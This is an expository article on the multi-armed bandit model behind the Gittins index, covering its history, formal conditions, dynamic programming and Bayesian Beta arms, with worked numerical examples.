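# Simple Families of Alternative Bandit Processes: The Model Behind the Gittins Index

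## What problem does the model describe, and what background does it need?

A simple family of alternative bandit processes is a mathematical model of repeated choice among several random processes. At each step the decision maker advances exactly one process and collects a reward from it, while the others stay unchanged. The aim is to maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. The model belongs to decision theory and applied probability and is best known as the multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with different unknown odds and has to decide which lever to pull next. Each process in the model is called an "arm".

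Suppose a doctor has two drugs for the same illness, treats patients one at a time, and sees whether each patient recovers before the next one arrives. Drug 1 has cured 2 patients and failed to cure 3. Drug 2 has cured 6 and failed to cure 7. The doctor started with no idea of either cure rate, so every value between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely. After s cures and f failures, the chance that a drug cures the next patient is then (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). This is 3/7, or 0.429, for drug 1 and 7/15, or 0.467, for drug 2, so drug 2 looks like the better choice for the nineteenth patient.

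Weber's Cambridge talk *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* uses this pair of drugs to show that the doctor should pick drug 1, assuming that patients keep coming and that a cure counts 10% less with each successive patient. The doctor knows less about drug 1, so its estimated cure rate can still change a lot. One more cure would raise either drug's estimate to exactly one half (4/8 and 8/16). A second would put drug 1 at 0.556 and drug 2 at only 0.529, and a third would widen the gap. Failures would also lower drug 1's estimate faster, but that matters less because the doctor can always go back to drug 2 after a few patients, whereas a good run on drug 1 would benefit many later patients.

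The policy of always taking the option with the best current estimate is called "greedy". Edwards (2016), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Bayes Sequential Decision Problems*, traces its failure to this asymmetry, since it puts no value on information. Looking one step further ahead doesn't fully repair it, because the value of a choice depends on every choice that may follow it. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, illustrate this with boxes. You hold an open box worth 10, and you may pay 1 each to open two closed ones before keeping the single best prize. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing; box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. If you could open only one more, box 1 would be better, with an expected net result of 11 against 10.6. But you can open the other box after a disappointment, so starting with box 2 yields 11.4 on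 average and starting with box 1 only 11.3.

### Chains, policies and beliefs

A Markov chain is a random process that moves among states, where the chances for the next state depend only on the present one. A token in a game of snakes and ladders moves this way. *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) gives an example closer to the subject. A player has two coins of unknown bias, earns a dollar for every head, and follows the rule of keeping the same coin after heads and switching after tails. The state is the current coin and its last result, so there are four states, and the two biases determine the chances of moving between them. Robbins could therefore calculate the rule's long-run earnings. At worst, the rule earns about 17 cents less per toss than always using the better coin, whereas picking a coin at random and keeping it can earn up to 50 cents less.

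A Markov decision process adds choices to a Markov chain. In each state someone picks an action, and the state and the action determine the chances of the next state and the reward. For example, a factory owner decides every morning whether to run a worn machine or repair it. Running it earns money today but makes a breakdown more likely tomorrow.

A policy is a rule that chooses the next action based on what has happened so far. "Repair once the wear passes a certain level" is a policy for the factory owner, and Robbins's stick-or-switch rule is one for the coin problem.

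Discounting gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor β between 0 and 1, a reward received t steps from now is multiplied by β^t, so at β = 0.9 a cure ten patients from now counts as about 0.35 of a cure today. One cure per step forever then adds up to 1/(1 − β), or 10, instead of infinity. Edwards argues that interest on money is seldom the main reason to use a constant discount factor, and that critics who call it artificial tend to misunderstand its purpose. Projects get cancelled and machines break down, and an undiscounted problem with a constant chance 1 − β of ending at every step (one in ten at β = 0.9) is mathematically equivalent to a discounted one that never ends.

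A stopping time is a rule for when to stop that uses only what one has already seen. Weber describes stopping times as "times recognisable when they occur". "Give up on the drug after its second failure" is a stopping time, but "stop just before the second failure" is not, because nobody can identify that moment until it has passed. Stopping times matter here because anyone who tries an uncertain option also has to decide when to abandon it.

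The prior and posterior are beliefs about an unknown quantity before and after seeing some data, each expressed as a probability distribution. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each possible value by the probability of the data under that value, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. For example, if you think a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and one toss comes up heads, your posterior probability that it is two-headed is 2/3. This posterior then becomes the prior for the next toss. Because the next belief depends only on the present belief and the new result, a belief can serve as a state in a Markov chain, which is how learning problems fit the model.

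### Working backwards

Listing every possible course of action is infeasible even for modest problems. Edwards gives the example of a problem with 30 stages and three actions at each stage, which has more than 10^14 sequences of actions, even without counting chance outcomes. Dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, avoids the list. It uses the observation that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to. One can therefore start at the end, work out what each final state is worth, use those values to judge the decisions one step earlier, and continue back to the present.

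An example with two patients shows this. An old drug is known to have a cure rate of 0.55. A new drug is untried, and every cure rate is equally likely for it, so its first patient recovers with probability 0.5. If the doctor gives the first patient the new drug and it works, the estimate of its cure rate rises to 2/3, and the doctor should use it again for the second patient. If it fails, the estimate falls to 1/3, and the doctor should use the old drug. Each outcome has probability 1/2, so the second patient's chance of recovery is on average (0.667 + 0.55)/2, or 0.608. If the first patient gets the old drug, the doctor learns nothing, and the second patient's chance stays at 0.55.

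For the first patient, with β = 0.9, starting with the old drug is worth 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 1.045 cures, and starting with the new one is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.608 = 1.0475. The new drug is therefore the slightly better choice, despite its lower estimated cure rate. At β = 0.8 the totals are 0.99 for the old drug and 0.987 for the new one. The old drug is now better because the benefit to the second patient of trying the new drug counts for too little to make up for the first patient's lower chance of a cure.

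A problem without an end has no last stage to work backward from, but discounting lets one treat the process as if it stopped at a distant stage and lose almost nothing. At β = 0.9, all the cures after the hundredth patient together count for less than a thousandth of one cure today.

Dynamic programming is hard to use with many arms because the state has to describe all of them at once, so the numbers of states multiply. If each arm can be in 100 states, two arms have 10,000 joint states and ten arms have 10^20. Niño-Mora (2023), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, identifies this "curse of dimensionality" as the obstacle to solving the bandit problem in the conventional way. Edwards reports that four arms with success-or-failure rewards are already too many in practice. Two arms are manageable on a modern computer. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem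 with Binary Responses*, computed the best choice in every possible situation for trials of up to 1,440 patients, using 32 gigabytes of memory.

### From Thompson to Gittins

The problem predates the methods for solving it. In 1933 William Thompson, at Yale, asked how to divide patients between two treatments while the evidence was still coming in, and argued that there could be "no objection to the use of data, however meagre". He worked with priors and posteriors. In the interview *Celebrating 70* (2012), the statistician Don Berry says the paper focused on computing the probability that one treatment is better than the other. Thompson wanted to use that probability to guide the allocation, so that fewer patients would get the worse treatment, but he did not work out the best possible policy.

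Robbins, apparently unaware of Thompson's work, posed the two-coin problem again in 1952, without a prior and with the biases fixed but unknown. Robbins found a rule whose average earnings per toss approach those of the better coin, whatever the biases are. The rule tosses each coin at certain prearranged moments, which grow ever rarer, and otherwise tosses the coin with the better average so far. This guarantee concerns the very long run and leaves open how much the player loses along the way. Robbins wrote of the problems in the paper that "optimum solutions to these problems are not known".

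According to Jacko, the phrase "two-armed bandit" first appeared in print in a 1956 paper by Bradt, Johnson and Karlin. They returned to priors and considered a fixed number of pulls. They found the structure of the best policy hard to determine in general, but the case where one arm's success probability is known has a simple solution. The unknown arm then has a critical number, which depends on the current belief about that arm and on how many pulls remain. The best policy pulls the unknown arm exactly when this number is at least as high as the known probability. In the same year, Bellman treated the endless discounted version, again with one known arm. There the critical number depends only on the belief and the discount factor β. For an untried arm at β = 0.9, it is 0.703 according to Weber's table. So a doctor with a long line of patients should try a new drug with an even chance of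 working before settling for an old one known to cure 70%.

Neither result covered two or more unknown arms. Gluss extended Bellman's approach to two unknown arms in 1962, and two years later Steck programmed it on a Univac 1105 computer, stopping the calculation after 25 steps. This gave numbers for small cases but no insight into the general one. The general problem also looked hard in principle, because the value of experimenting with an arm depends on the alternatives one could fall back on. When those are also uncertain, the value of experimenting with each arm seems to depend on all the others. Bellman's critical number measures an unknown arm against a known one, and his derivation does not imply that comparing two such numbers is the right way to choose between two unknown arms.

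The problem was known for being difficult. Peter Whittle, a mathematician who later gave a proof of the solution, wrote that it had so drained Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone proposed dropping it over Germany as "the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage". Whittle also told of a colleague asking an eminent researcher how they would react to news of a solution. The researcher replied that the problem was "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

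By then John Gittins and David Jones may already have solved it. They started from the problem of screening chemical compounds as possible drugs. They read their paper at the European Meeting of Statisticians in Budapest in 1972, and it appeared in print in 1974. Gittins's 1979 paper, *Bandit Processes and Dynamic Allocation Indices*, used the same theory for clinical trials, job scheduling and a class of search problems. "Dynamic allocation index" was the original name for the Gittins index.

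The index was not entirely new. Niño-Mora notes that Bellman had already introduced it for the success-or-failure case with one known arm, and *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) credits Bradt, Johnson and Karlin with a similar index for a fixed number of pulls, which Gittins seems not to have known about. Gittins and Jones proved that such indices are enough to solve the problem when all the arms are uncertain. As Berry describes it, a problem with k arms breaks up into k two-armed problems, each with one known arm.

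Every arm in a simple family of alternative bandit processes has a Gittins index, a number that depends only on the discount factor and that arm's own state, rewards and transition probabilities. Advancing an arm with the highest index at every step maximizes the expected discounted reward.

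## What exactly is a simple family of alternative bandit processes?

A bandit process is a Markov decision process with only two actions. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey that takes its definition from Gittins's 1979 paper, calls them control 1 and control 0. Control 1 advances the process, which yields a reward and moves to a new state at random. Control 0 freezes the process, so it yields no reward and stays in the same state.

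Bandit process i consists of a set of states, a reward function r_i and a transition law P_i. Its present state is x_i, and advancing it from that state earns the reward r_i(x_i). P_i(x, y) is the probability that advancing the process from state x takes it to state y.

Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, give an example of a process with rewards of 16, 19, 30 and 4 in states 1 to 4. Advancing the process from state 1 yields 16. The process then moves to state 3 with probability 0.8, moves to state 4 with probability 0.1, or stays in state 1 with probability 0.1. The next advance therefore yields 0.8 × 30 + 0.1 × 16 + 0.1 × 4 = 26 on average. If the process reaches state 3 and the player then leaves it alone for fifty steps, it stays in state 3, and the next advance still yields 30.

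Rewards are often random even when the state is known. Because the aim concerns only expected reward, r_i(x_i) can stand for the average reward from that state. For example, a drug with a known cure rate of 0.55 becomes an arm with a single state that gives a reward of 0.55 at every step, instead of sometimes 1 and sometimes 0. An arm that gives the same known reward at every step is called a sure arm.

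Almost anything can serve as a state, as long as it determines the probabilities of what happens next. A state can be the wear on a machine, the number of items someone has already taken from a list, or a belief about an unknown cure rate. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, call the version with beliefs as states the "classical" one. There can also be infinitely many states, as in Banks and Sundaram's example of arms whose state can be any number from 0 to 1.

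### The family and its policies

A simple family of alternative bandit processes consists of K bandit processes, or arms. At each time t = 0, 1, 2, …, the decision maker picks one arm i. That arm yields a reward r_i(x_i(t)), where x_i(t) is its state at time t, and moves to state y with probability P_i(x_i(t), y). The other arms do not change state.

Weber (2013), in *Bandit Processes and Index Policies*, adds that the decision maker knows the current state of every arm, including the idle ones. The rewards and transition probabilities are also known, so the only uncertainty is which state an arm will move to next. The model can still describe learning because an arm's state can be the decision maker's belief. For example, a person who doesn't know a drug's cure rate still knows what they believe about it.

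Write R(t) for the reward that the chosen arm pays at time t. The objective is to make

E[R(0) + β R(1) + β² R(2) + β³ R(3) + …]

as large as possible, where E denotes the expected value and β is the discount factor.

Banks and Sundaram define a history as the record of all the arms' states and all the choices so far, and a policy as a function that assigns an arm to every history. Baas, Boucherie and Braaksma (2023), in *A Sampling-Based Gittins Index Approximation*, also allow policies that choose an arm at random, with probabilities that depend on the history. No policy may depend on states that the arms have not yet reached.

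This class is very large, but we can ignore most of it. Banks and Sundaram note that there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the present states of the K arms, not on how or when the arms reached them. This is because the present states already determine the probabilities of everything that follows. Many policies still remain. Two copies of the four-state arm have 16 joint states, and choosing one of two arms in each gives 2^16 = 65,536 policies.

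Each arm is like a stack of sealed envelopes, where the nth envelope holds the reward from the arm's nth advance. An arm's state doesn't change while it is idle, so an envelope's contents don't depend on when it is opened. Baas and colleagues therefore index an arm's state by how many times the policy has advanced it, not by time. A policy only decides the order in which to open envelopes from the K stacks. Opening one may reveal something about the rest of its own stack, but nothing about the others.

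### The conditions

The definition amounts to eight conditions.

1. The arms are independent. What happens on one arm neither changes the chances on another nor gives any information about them. Two doses of the same drug break this condition, because a cure with one dose is a reason to expect more from the other.
2. The decision maker advances exactly one arm at each step. A hospital that treats three patients at once, possibly with different drugs, breaks it. Doing nothing is possible only if the family includes an arm for that purpose, which can be a sure arm that pays 0.
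3. Idle arms stay frozen. A machine that rusts while nobody uses it breaks this condition. An arm of that kind is called restless.
4. The reward depends only on the present state of the arm that the decision maker advances. It depends neither on the states of the other arms nor on earlier choices. A fee for changing arms breaks this condition. Banks and Sundaram, who study such fees, have to add the arm last used to the description of the state.
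5. There is no choice within an arm. Once the decision maker has picked an arm, chance alone determines its next state. A drug breaks this condition if the doctor also has to choose the dose each time.
6. All K arms are available at every step. No arm arrives late, expires or has to wait until another one is finished.
7. A single discount factor β, strictly between 0 and 1, applies at every step and to every arm.
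8. The rewards are bounded, or at least the expected discounted total from each arm is finite.

Some of these conditions can be weakened with the index rule still optimal, but the rule is generally not optimal without others, such as the freezing of idle arms.

Condition 8 ensures that the total to be maximized is well defined. In his 1982 textbook, Whittle requires every reward to lie between A(1 − β) and B(1 − β) for some constants A and B (pages reproduced in Heckman's 2021 lecture slides, *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning*). The weights 1, β, β² and so on add up to 1/(1 − β), so the discounted total lies between A and B under any policy.

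Fixed bounds on rewards are too strict for some useful arms, such as one whose state is an estimate of an average that could be any number. Baas and colleagues use a weaker requirement. If a single arm is advanced forever, the expected sum of the discounted absolute values of its rewards must be finite from every starting state. An arm whose reward starts at 1 and grows by 5% with each advance has no upper limit on its rewards, but it meets this requirement at β = 0.9. Each discounted reward is 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 times the one before, so the sum is 1/(1 − 0.945), or about 18.2. If the reward grew by 15% instead, each discounted reward would be 1.035 times the one before and the sum would be infinite.

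Testing each arm separately is enough. A policy must open an arm's first n − 1 envelopes before the nth, so dividing time among several arms can only delay each arm's rewards. No policy can therefore collect more than the sum of the K separate amounts.

In the model's name, "alternative" means that the processes compete for the same step, so the others wait while one advances. "Simple" means that no further rules govern the choice. No new arms turn up along the way, no arm has to wait for others to finish, and there is no separate option to end the whole process. Glazebrook (1979), in *Stoppable families of alternative bandit processes*, studied families with that last option. At each step one either advances an arm or stops for good and decides in favor of one of them, as a doctor does by ending a trial and adopting one of the drugs.

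The model goes by several names. The textbook *Multi-armed Bandit Allocation Indices* (Gittins, Glazebrook and Weber, 2011) uses the full phrase as a section title. Baas and colleagues leave out "simple" but describe the same model. According to *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015), specialists also call multi-armed bandits "classic" when their idle arms do not change state.

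### Discounting as a chance of ending

Discounting by β is equivalent to having no discounting but a constant probability 1 − β that the whole problem ends after each step, regardless of the states of the arms and the decision maker's past choices.

The decision maker collects the reward at time t only if the problem has survived t chances of ending, which has probability β^t. Survival has nothing to do with the arms, so the reward at time t contributes β^t × E[R(t)] to the expected total. Adding up over all t gives

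E[R(0)] + β E[R(1)] + β² E[R(2)] + …,

which is the discounted objective. (Condition 8 is what allows one to move the expectation inside an infinite sum.)

Every policy therefore earns the same expected amount in both problems. Both problems also allow the same policies, because someone who still has a choice to make has learned only that the problem hasn't ended yet, which they would know anyway. So a policy that is best in one problem is best in the other.

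The version that can end lasts a random number of steps, with an average of 1/(1 − β). The average is 100 steps at β = 0.99 and 10 at β = 0.9. Even so, at β = 0.9 the problem is more likely than not to end within seven steps, because a few long runs pull the average up.

Because the chance of ending is constant, a policy can ignore how many steps have passed. At β = 0.9, a problem that has already lasted fifty steps still has ten more to go on average, just as it did at the start. In a trial with exactly 100 patients, however, the number already treated does matter, because a doctor has much more reason to experiment with 91 patients still to come than with one, even if the evidence on the drugs is identical.

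### Two rows of known rewards

Discounting alone can make the order of play hard to choose, even with no chance involved. Weber illustrates the model with two arms that pay out fixed rows of rewards:

- Row A: 3, 10, 4, 9, 12, 1
- Row B: 5, 6, 2, 15, 2, 7

Suppose both rows continue with zeros forever. Each row is a bandit process whose state is the number of rewards already taken, from 0 to 6. Advancing row A from state 0 yields 3 and leads to state 1 with certainty, advancing it from state 1 yields 10, and so on. Advancing a row from state 6 yields nothing and leaves it in state 6. Weber points out that in practice one has to choose without knowing the future sequences. Here both sequences are known, so one can compare orders of play directly.

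Weber's slides show the order that results from always taking the larger of the two next rewards. It starts with 5 and 6 from row B, switches to row A when the next rewards are 3 and 2, and stays there until the 12. The table compares this order with two others at β = 0.9.

| Order of play | Rewards in the order received | Discounted total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the larger next reward | 5, 6, 3, 10, 4, 9, 12, 2, 15, 2, 7, 1 | 45.38 |
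| Four from B, five from A, two from B, one from A | 5, 6, 2, 15, 3, 10, 4, 9, 12, 2, 7, 1 | 45.95 |
| Five from A, six from B, one from A | 3, 10, 4, 9, 12, 5, 6, 2, 15, 2, 7, 1 | 46.76 |

The order at the bottom is the best of the 924 ways to interleave the two rows, although it starts with the smaller reward. It differs from the order at the top only in the sequence of its first seven rewards, which in both orders are 5 and 6 from row B and 3, 10, 4, 9 and 12 from row A.

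Discounted from time 0, row A's block 3, 10, 4, 9, 12 is worth 29.67, and the block 5, 6 is worth 10.4. Putting row A's block first moves it two steps earlier, which raises its contribution from 0.81 × 29.67 to the full 29.67, a gain of 5.64. The 5 and 6 then arrive five steps later, which multiplies their value by 0.59 and loses 4.26. The difference of 1.38 is the gap between the top and bottom totals. Always taking the larger next reward goes wrong because it delays the 3 at the front of row A, and the 10, 9 and 12 become available only after the 3 is taken.

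The answer depends on β. At β = 0.4, later rewards are discounted so heavily that the order at the top beats the one at the bottom by about 0.16. As β approaches 1, the differences between the orders shrink to zero, because every order eventually collects the same total of 76.

With real arms, unlike these rows, the player can't see the good block in advance. How long to stay with an arm then depends on the rewards it gives along the way, so a stopping time must replace a fixed number of steps.

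### The dynamic programming equation

In principle, one can find the best policy by working backwards. Let F(x_1, …, x_K) be the largest expected discounted total that any policy can achieve when the arms are in states x_1, …, x_K. If the decision maker advances arm i now and chooses as well as possible afterward, the result is an immediate r_i(x_i) plus β times the expected value of F at the new joint state. Only arm i's entry in that joint state has changed. The best choice is the arm for which this sum is largest, so

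F(x_1, …, x_K) = max over i of { r_i(x_i) + β Σ_y P_i(x_i, y) F(x_1, …, y, …, x_K) },

where Σ_y adds over all states y that arm i can move to, and y takes the place of x_i.

The two rows illustrate the equation. Write F(a, b) for the value when the player has already taken a rewards from row A and b from row B. F(6, 6) is 0, because only zeros remain. F(5, 6) is 1 and F(6, 5) is 7, because only one nonzero reward is left in each state. In state (5, 5), row A has a 1 left and row B has a 7. Taking the 1 first gives 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3, and taking the 7 first gives 7 + 0.9 × 1 = 7.9, so F(5, 5) = 7.9.

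One step earlier, in joint state (5, 4), row A has a reward of 1 left, and row B has rewards of 2 and then 7. Row B alone is worth 2 + 0.9 × 7 = 8.3, so advancing row A gives 1 + 0.9 × 8.3 = 8.47. Advancing row B gives 2 + 0.9 × 7.9 = 9.11, which is higher, so row B is the right choice and F(5, 4) = 9.11.

Continuing in this way through all 49 joint states leads back to the start, where advancing row A gives 3 + 0.9 × 48.62 = 46.76 and advancing row B gives 5 + 0.9 × 45.50 = 45.95. These are the bottom and middle totals in the table, so the middle order is the best possible after starting with row B.

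Most families have no final state to start from, but the equation still determines F. Whittle's textbook, in the pages that Heckman reproduces, calls F the equation's unique bounded solution. To see why it is unique, suppose two bounded solutions differ by at most d, where d is the smallest such bound. Because both satisfy the equation, which multiplies the future value by β, they differ by at most β × d everywhere, which is smaller than d unless d is zero.

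The same argument gives a way to calculate F. We start with any guess, such as zero everywhere, put it into the right-hand side and take the result as the next guess. Each pass through all the joint states multiplies the largest possible error by β, so after 100 passes at β = 0.9, the error is less than 0.003% of its starting value. Picking the maximizing arm in every joint state then gives an optimal or nearly optimal policy.

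The curse of dimensionality makes the joint problem hard to solve. Chakravorty and Mahajan note that if each of n arms has m states, the work grows in proportion to m^n. Ten arms with 100 states each have 10^20 joint states, so a computer that handled a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years for a single pass.

Yet the same ten arms have only 1,000 separate states, 100 for each arm. An eleventh arm would add 100 separate states but multiply the number of joint states by 100. The whole problem can be described with 1,000 rewards and at most 100,000 transition probabilities. There are so many joint states only because F has to cover every combination of the arms' states, even though the arms never influence one another. Gittins and Jones proved that one number for each of the 1,000 separate states is enough to choose optimally.

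## How does an arm with an unknown success probability become a bandit process?

The model requires the decision maker to know every arm's transition probabilities and current state, but a gambler at a slot machine seems to know neither. The machine pays out with a fixed probability θ, which the gambler can only estimate from the results so far. If θ were the state, the state would never change and the gambler could never observe it. The slot machine problem gave the model its nickname, yet it doesn't appear to fit the model, and neither does the problem of the doctor with two new drugs.

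An arm with an unknown success probability θ fits the model if its state is the gambler's belief about θ, which the gambler knows and updates by Bayes' rule after each pull. The chance that the next pull succeeds, which statisticians call the predictive probability, is the average of θ over this belief. The gambler therefore knows the transition law.

The next pull succeeds with probability θ, but a gambler who doesn't know θ should plan with its average value given the results so far. Suppose a warehouse holds a huge number of machines whose values of θ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we pull each machine five times and keep only those that gave exactly 2 successes and 3 failures. The remaining machines still differ in θ, but about 3/7 of them will succeed on the next pull. A gambler who owns one of them can't tell which one it is, so 3/7 is the right probability to plan with.

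Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, justify the construction in the same way. The posterior contains all the information in the data about θ, so it gives the correct distribution for the next reward. One could even simulate the arm by drawing a new θ from the current belief before each pull, using it for that pull only, and updating the belief with the result. Every sequence of results would have the same probability as if one θ were drawn at the start and used for every pull.

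### The update

In general a belief about θ is a whole curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, which would make an awkward state. The Beta distributions reduce it to two numbers. For positive a and b, the density of Beta(a, b) at θ is proportional to

θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1).

The Beta(1, 1) distribution is flat, so it describes someone who finds every value of θ equally likely. The name "Beta" is unrelated to the discount factor β.

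A success has probability θ, so Bayes' rule multiplies the density by θ and rescales it, giving a density proportional to θ^a × (1 − θ)^(b−1), which is Beta(a + 1, b). A failure has probability 1 − θ, and the same step gives Beta(a, b + 1). The belief always stays in the Beta family, which makes the Beta distribution a conjugate prior for success-or-failure data. *Approximation Algorithms for Bayesian Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2013) interprets Beta(a, b) as the belief of someone who started from the uniform belief and has since seen a − 1 successes and b − 1 failures. Of the two drugs from the start, the one with 2 cures and 3 failures is in state (3, 4), and the one with 6 cures and 7 failures is in state (7, 8).

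The predictive probability is the mean of the belief. For whole numbers a and b, the area under θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1) is (a − 1)!(b − 1)!/(a + b − 1)!. Weighting the curve by θ raises a by one, so the mean is the ratio of two such areas:

[a!(b − 1)!/(a + b)!] ÷ [(a − 1)!(b − 1)!/(a + b − 1)!] = a/(a + b).

The same formula holds when a and b are not whole numbers. The complete description of the arm is then short:

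- The state is (a, b).
- Advancing the arm from (a, b) yields an expected reward of a/(a + b).
- The arm moves to (a + 1, b) with probability a/(a + b) and to (a, b + 1) with probability b/(a + b).

*Bandit Algorithms* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) gives this arm, started at (1, 1), as an example of the general model and leaves the reader to check that it matches the gambler's problem. Most of that check comes later, but three pulls of an untried arm show how the chain behaves.

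| Pulls so far | Possible states, all equally likely | Chance that the next pull succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1/2 |
| 1 | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 2/3, 1/3 |
| 2 | (3, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) | 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| 3 | (4, 1), (3, 2), (2, 3), (1, 4) | 4/5, 3/5, 2/5, 1/5 |

For example, an untried arm can reach (2, 2) after two pulls by a success and then a failure, or by a failure and then a success. Each order has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, so the total probability is 1/3. A coin known to be fair gives three heads in three tosses with probability 1/8, but the untried arm gives three successes in three pulls with probability 1/4, because each success is evidence that θ is high and makes another success more likely.

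The order of the results does not affect their probability. Two successes followed by a failure have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. With the failure in the middle, the probability is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. Averaging θ²(1 − θ) over the uniform belief about the unknown θ gives the same number, 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

An urn with no unknown probability follows the same law as the arm. The urn starts with a white balls and b black balls, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same color. The chance of drawing white is a/(a + b), and a white draw changes the contents from (a, b) to (a + 1, b). If the draws continue forever, the proportion of white balls converges to a limit, which corresponds to θ. This limit differs from one run to the next and has a Beta(a, b) distribution.

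### Why the two objectives are equal

The doctor wants cures, but the reward from the arm described above is the posterior mean (the mean of the doctor's current beliefs about the success probability). Under every policy, the expected discounted total of these rewards equals the expected discounted number of cures.

For any policy, let i be the arm pulled at time t, let Y(t) be 1 if that pull succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let H(t) be the record of all earlier choices and results. Expected values here average over both the randomness of each pull and the doctor's uncertainty about the success probabilities.

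1. Suppose we knew H(t) and also the true success probabilities. The policy chooses arm i using H(t) alone, perhaps with some independent randomization, so the choice gives no further information about the coming result. The pull succeeds with probability θ_i.
2. Now suppose we know only H(t). We then average θ_i over the belief that H(t) has produced. The expected value of Y(t) given H(t) is therefore a_i/(a_i + b_i), where (a_i, b_i) is the present state of arm i. This is exactly the reward R(t) in the model.
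3. The average of Y(t) over all possible records equals the average of its conditional averages. This is the rule of iterated expectations, and it gives E[Y(t)] = E[R(t)].
4. Multiplying by β^t and adding up over t gives

E[Y(0) + β Y(1) + β² Y(2) + …] = E[R(0) + β R(1) + β² R(2) + …].

The two totals are equal for every policy, so a policy that maximizes one also maximizes the other. The argument requires that policies cannot look ahead. If a policy could see the result of a pull before deciding whether to make it, the choice would carry information about Y(t), and the first step would fail.

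We can check this numerically with the example of the doctor and two patients. With posterior means, starting with the new drug and going back to the old one (cure rate 0.55) only after a failure was worth 1.0475 cures at β = 0.9. Counting actual cures gives the same value. If the new drug's true cure rate is θ, the first patient recovers with probability θ and the second with probability θ² + (1 − θ) × 0.55. Under the uniform belief, θ averages 1/2 and θ² averages 1/3, so these probabilities average 0.5 and 0.6083, and the total is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6083 = 1.0475.

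The equality holds on average over the prior, but it can be far off for a particular drug. If an untried drug's true cure rate is 0.3, its first posterior mean of 0.5 is too high. A policy that is optimal on average can therefore do poorly when the prior is badly wrong. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that Bayesian methods make the best possible use of their assumptions, but a policy that relies on them too heavily can be brittle when they are false.

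### Checking the conditions

Several of the model's conditions hold immediately. The doctor treats one patient at a time, every drug is always available, the discount factor is the same throughout, and giving a drug involves no further choice. The rewards are probabilities, so they lie between 0 and 1. Three other conditions need an argument.

The arms must be independent, and this follows from independent priors. Suppose the prior density for two drugs is the product g_1(θ_1) × g_2(θ_2). After s_1 cures and f_1 failures with drug 1, and s_2 cures and f_2 failures with drug 2, the posterior is proportional to

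[g_1(θ_1) θ_1^(s_1) (1 − θ_1)^(f_1)] × [g_2(θ_2) θ_2^(s_2) (1 − θ_2)^(f_2)].

This is still a product, and each factor contains only its own drug's data, so the beliefs about the drugs stay independent no matter how the doctor has chosen between them. If the prior linked the drugs' success probabilities, as it should for two doses of the same drug, the index rule would no longer be optimal in general.

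An idle arm's state must not change. The doctor learns nothing about a drug that nobody is taking, so its a and b stay the same, provided θ is constant. If bacteria gradually become resistant to an antibiotic, the doctor should grow less sure of its cure rate even while it is out of use. Results must also arrive before the next choice. Otherwise an earlier patient's outcome can change the belief about one drug while the doctor is using another. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* finds that few trials meet this requirement. The most likely to do so are early-phase trials with quick outcomes and trials where patients join slowly, as with some rare diseases.

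Finally, the reward and the chances of the next state must depend only on the present state. They do, because both are functions of a and b. For a drug in state (3, 4), it doesn't matter whether the two cures came first or last, or how many patients took other drugs in between. The pair (a, b) is a sufficient statistic, meaning it keeps all the information about θ in the data.

### No drift without switching

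Although the posterior mean changes with every pull, it doesn't change on average. From state (a, b) the expected value of the next mean is

a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) + b/(a + b) × a/(a + b + 1) = a(a + b + 1)/[(a + b)(a + b + 1)] = a/(a + b).

Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. In a talk on the Gittins index, Kleinberg treats sampling arms like this one as the most special case of the model. Arms whose reward has no drift are more general, and arms with arbitrary rewards are more general still. The four-state arm described earlier does drift, since advancing it from state 1 raises its expected reward from 16 to 26. Such an arm can be worth advancing just because higher rewards are expected later.

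Later uses of a learning arm are no better on average than the first. If the doctor fixes the whole sequence of drugs in advance, each use of a drug cures with its starting probability a/(a + b), however much data accumulates. The best such plan gives every patient the drug with the highest starting probability. The doctor can do better only by letting the results decide when to switch drugs.

Suppose there is one untried arm and one sure arm that pays 0.5, with β = 0.9. Any sequence of pulls fixed in advance is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Another rule is to pull the untried arm once, then stay with it forever after a success or switch to the sure arm forever after a failure. After the first pull, the average reward per step is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.583, so the rule is worth 0.5 + 9 × 0.583 = 5.75. Someone who knew θ from the start would take the better arm forever and earn 6.25 on average. The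 rule isn't the best one, but it gains 0.75 of the 1.25 that full knowledge would add.

The mean after a success exceeds the mean after a failure by 1/(a + b + 1), so a pull provides less information as a + b grows. The gap is 1/8 for drug 1, in state (3, 4), and 1/16 for drug 2, in state (7, 8). After 98 pulls of an arm that started at (1, 1), the gap is below 0.01, and the arm behaves almost like a sure arm.

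### Counting the states

For Beta arms, the dynamic programming equation has only two possible futures for each choice:

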